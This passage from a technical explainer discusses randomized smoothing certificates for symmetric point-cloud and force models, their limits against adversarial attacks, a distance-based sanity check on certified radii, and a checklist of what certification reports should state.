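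The dispute depends largely on whether we know how far an attacker could have moved the input. Suppose we receive X′, certify it with radius r, and know that nobody could have moved the original X by more than r. Then X lies inside the certified ball around X′, so the smoothed model would have predicted the same class for X, even though we can't tell whether an attack took place. For a symmetric model, this holds even if the attacker also rotated or reordered the points, which partly answers Cullen and colleagues' further objection that ordinary distance limits do not cover geometric attacks.

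An instrument's specifications often give a limit on its measurement errors. The limit on an attacker's changes is usually unknown, and attackers can switch to changes that the certificate does not cover. The certificates in this field are therefore better suited to bounding the effect of errors with a known limit than to security.

Cullen and colleagues also note that a radius means little without knowing how far apart the data are. For point clouds, this can be measured as the correspondence distance from a test cloud to the nearest cloud of another class. If the model gives the two clouds different labels, their certified regions cannot overlap, so their radii cannot add up to more than this distance. If the sum is larger, at least one certificate is invalid. If it is much smaller, most of the distance between the two clouds is uncertified.

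### What a report should state

1. The base network, the noise, the aggregation rule, and whether the deployed system runs this same smoothed model.
2. The distance and its unit, the symmetry group, and any rescaling before the noise. The radius should also appear as a movement per point or atom.
3. Which changes the certificate leaves out, such as added points or different chemical elements.
4. For classifiers, the share of inputs that are correct and certified at several radii, with abstentions counted as errors, and the largest radius that the number of copies allows.
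5. For forces, the spread of δ across configurations, the test error in the same unit, and whether δ includes center smoothing's factor of three.
6. The number of noisy copies, whether the system discarded any, and whether the failure probability applies to each input or to the whole test set.
7. The number format, the hardware, and how the program generates and adds the noise.
8. The result of a symmetry test in which the noise is transformed together with the input.
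9. The computing time for a prediction and for a certificate.
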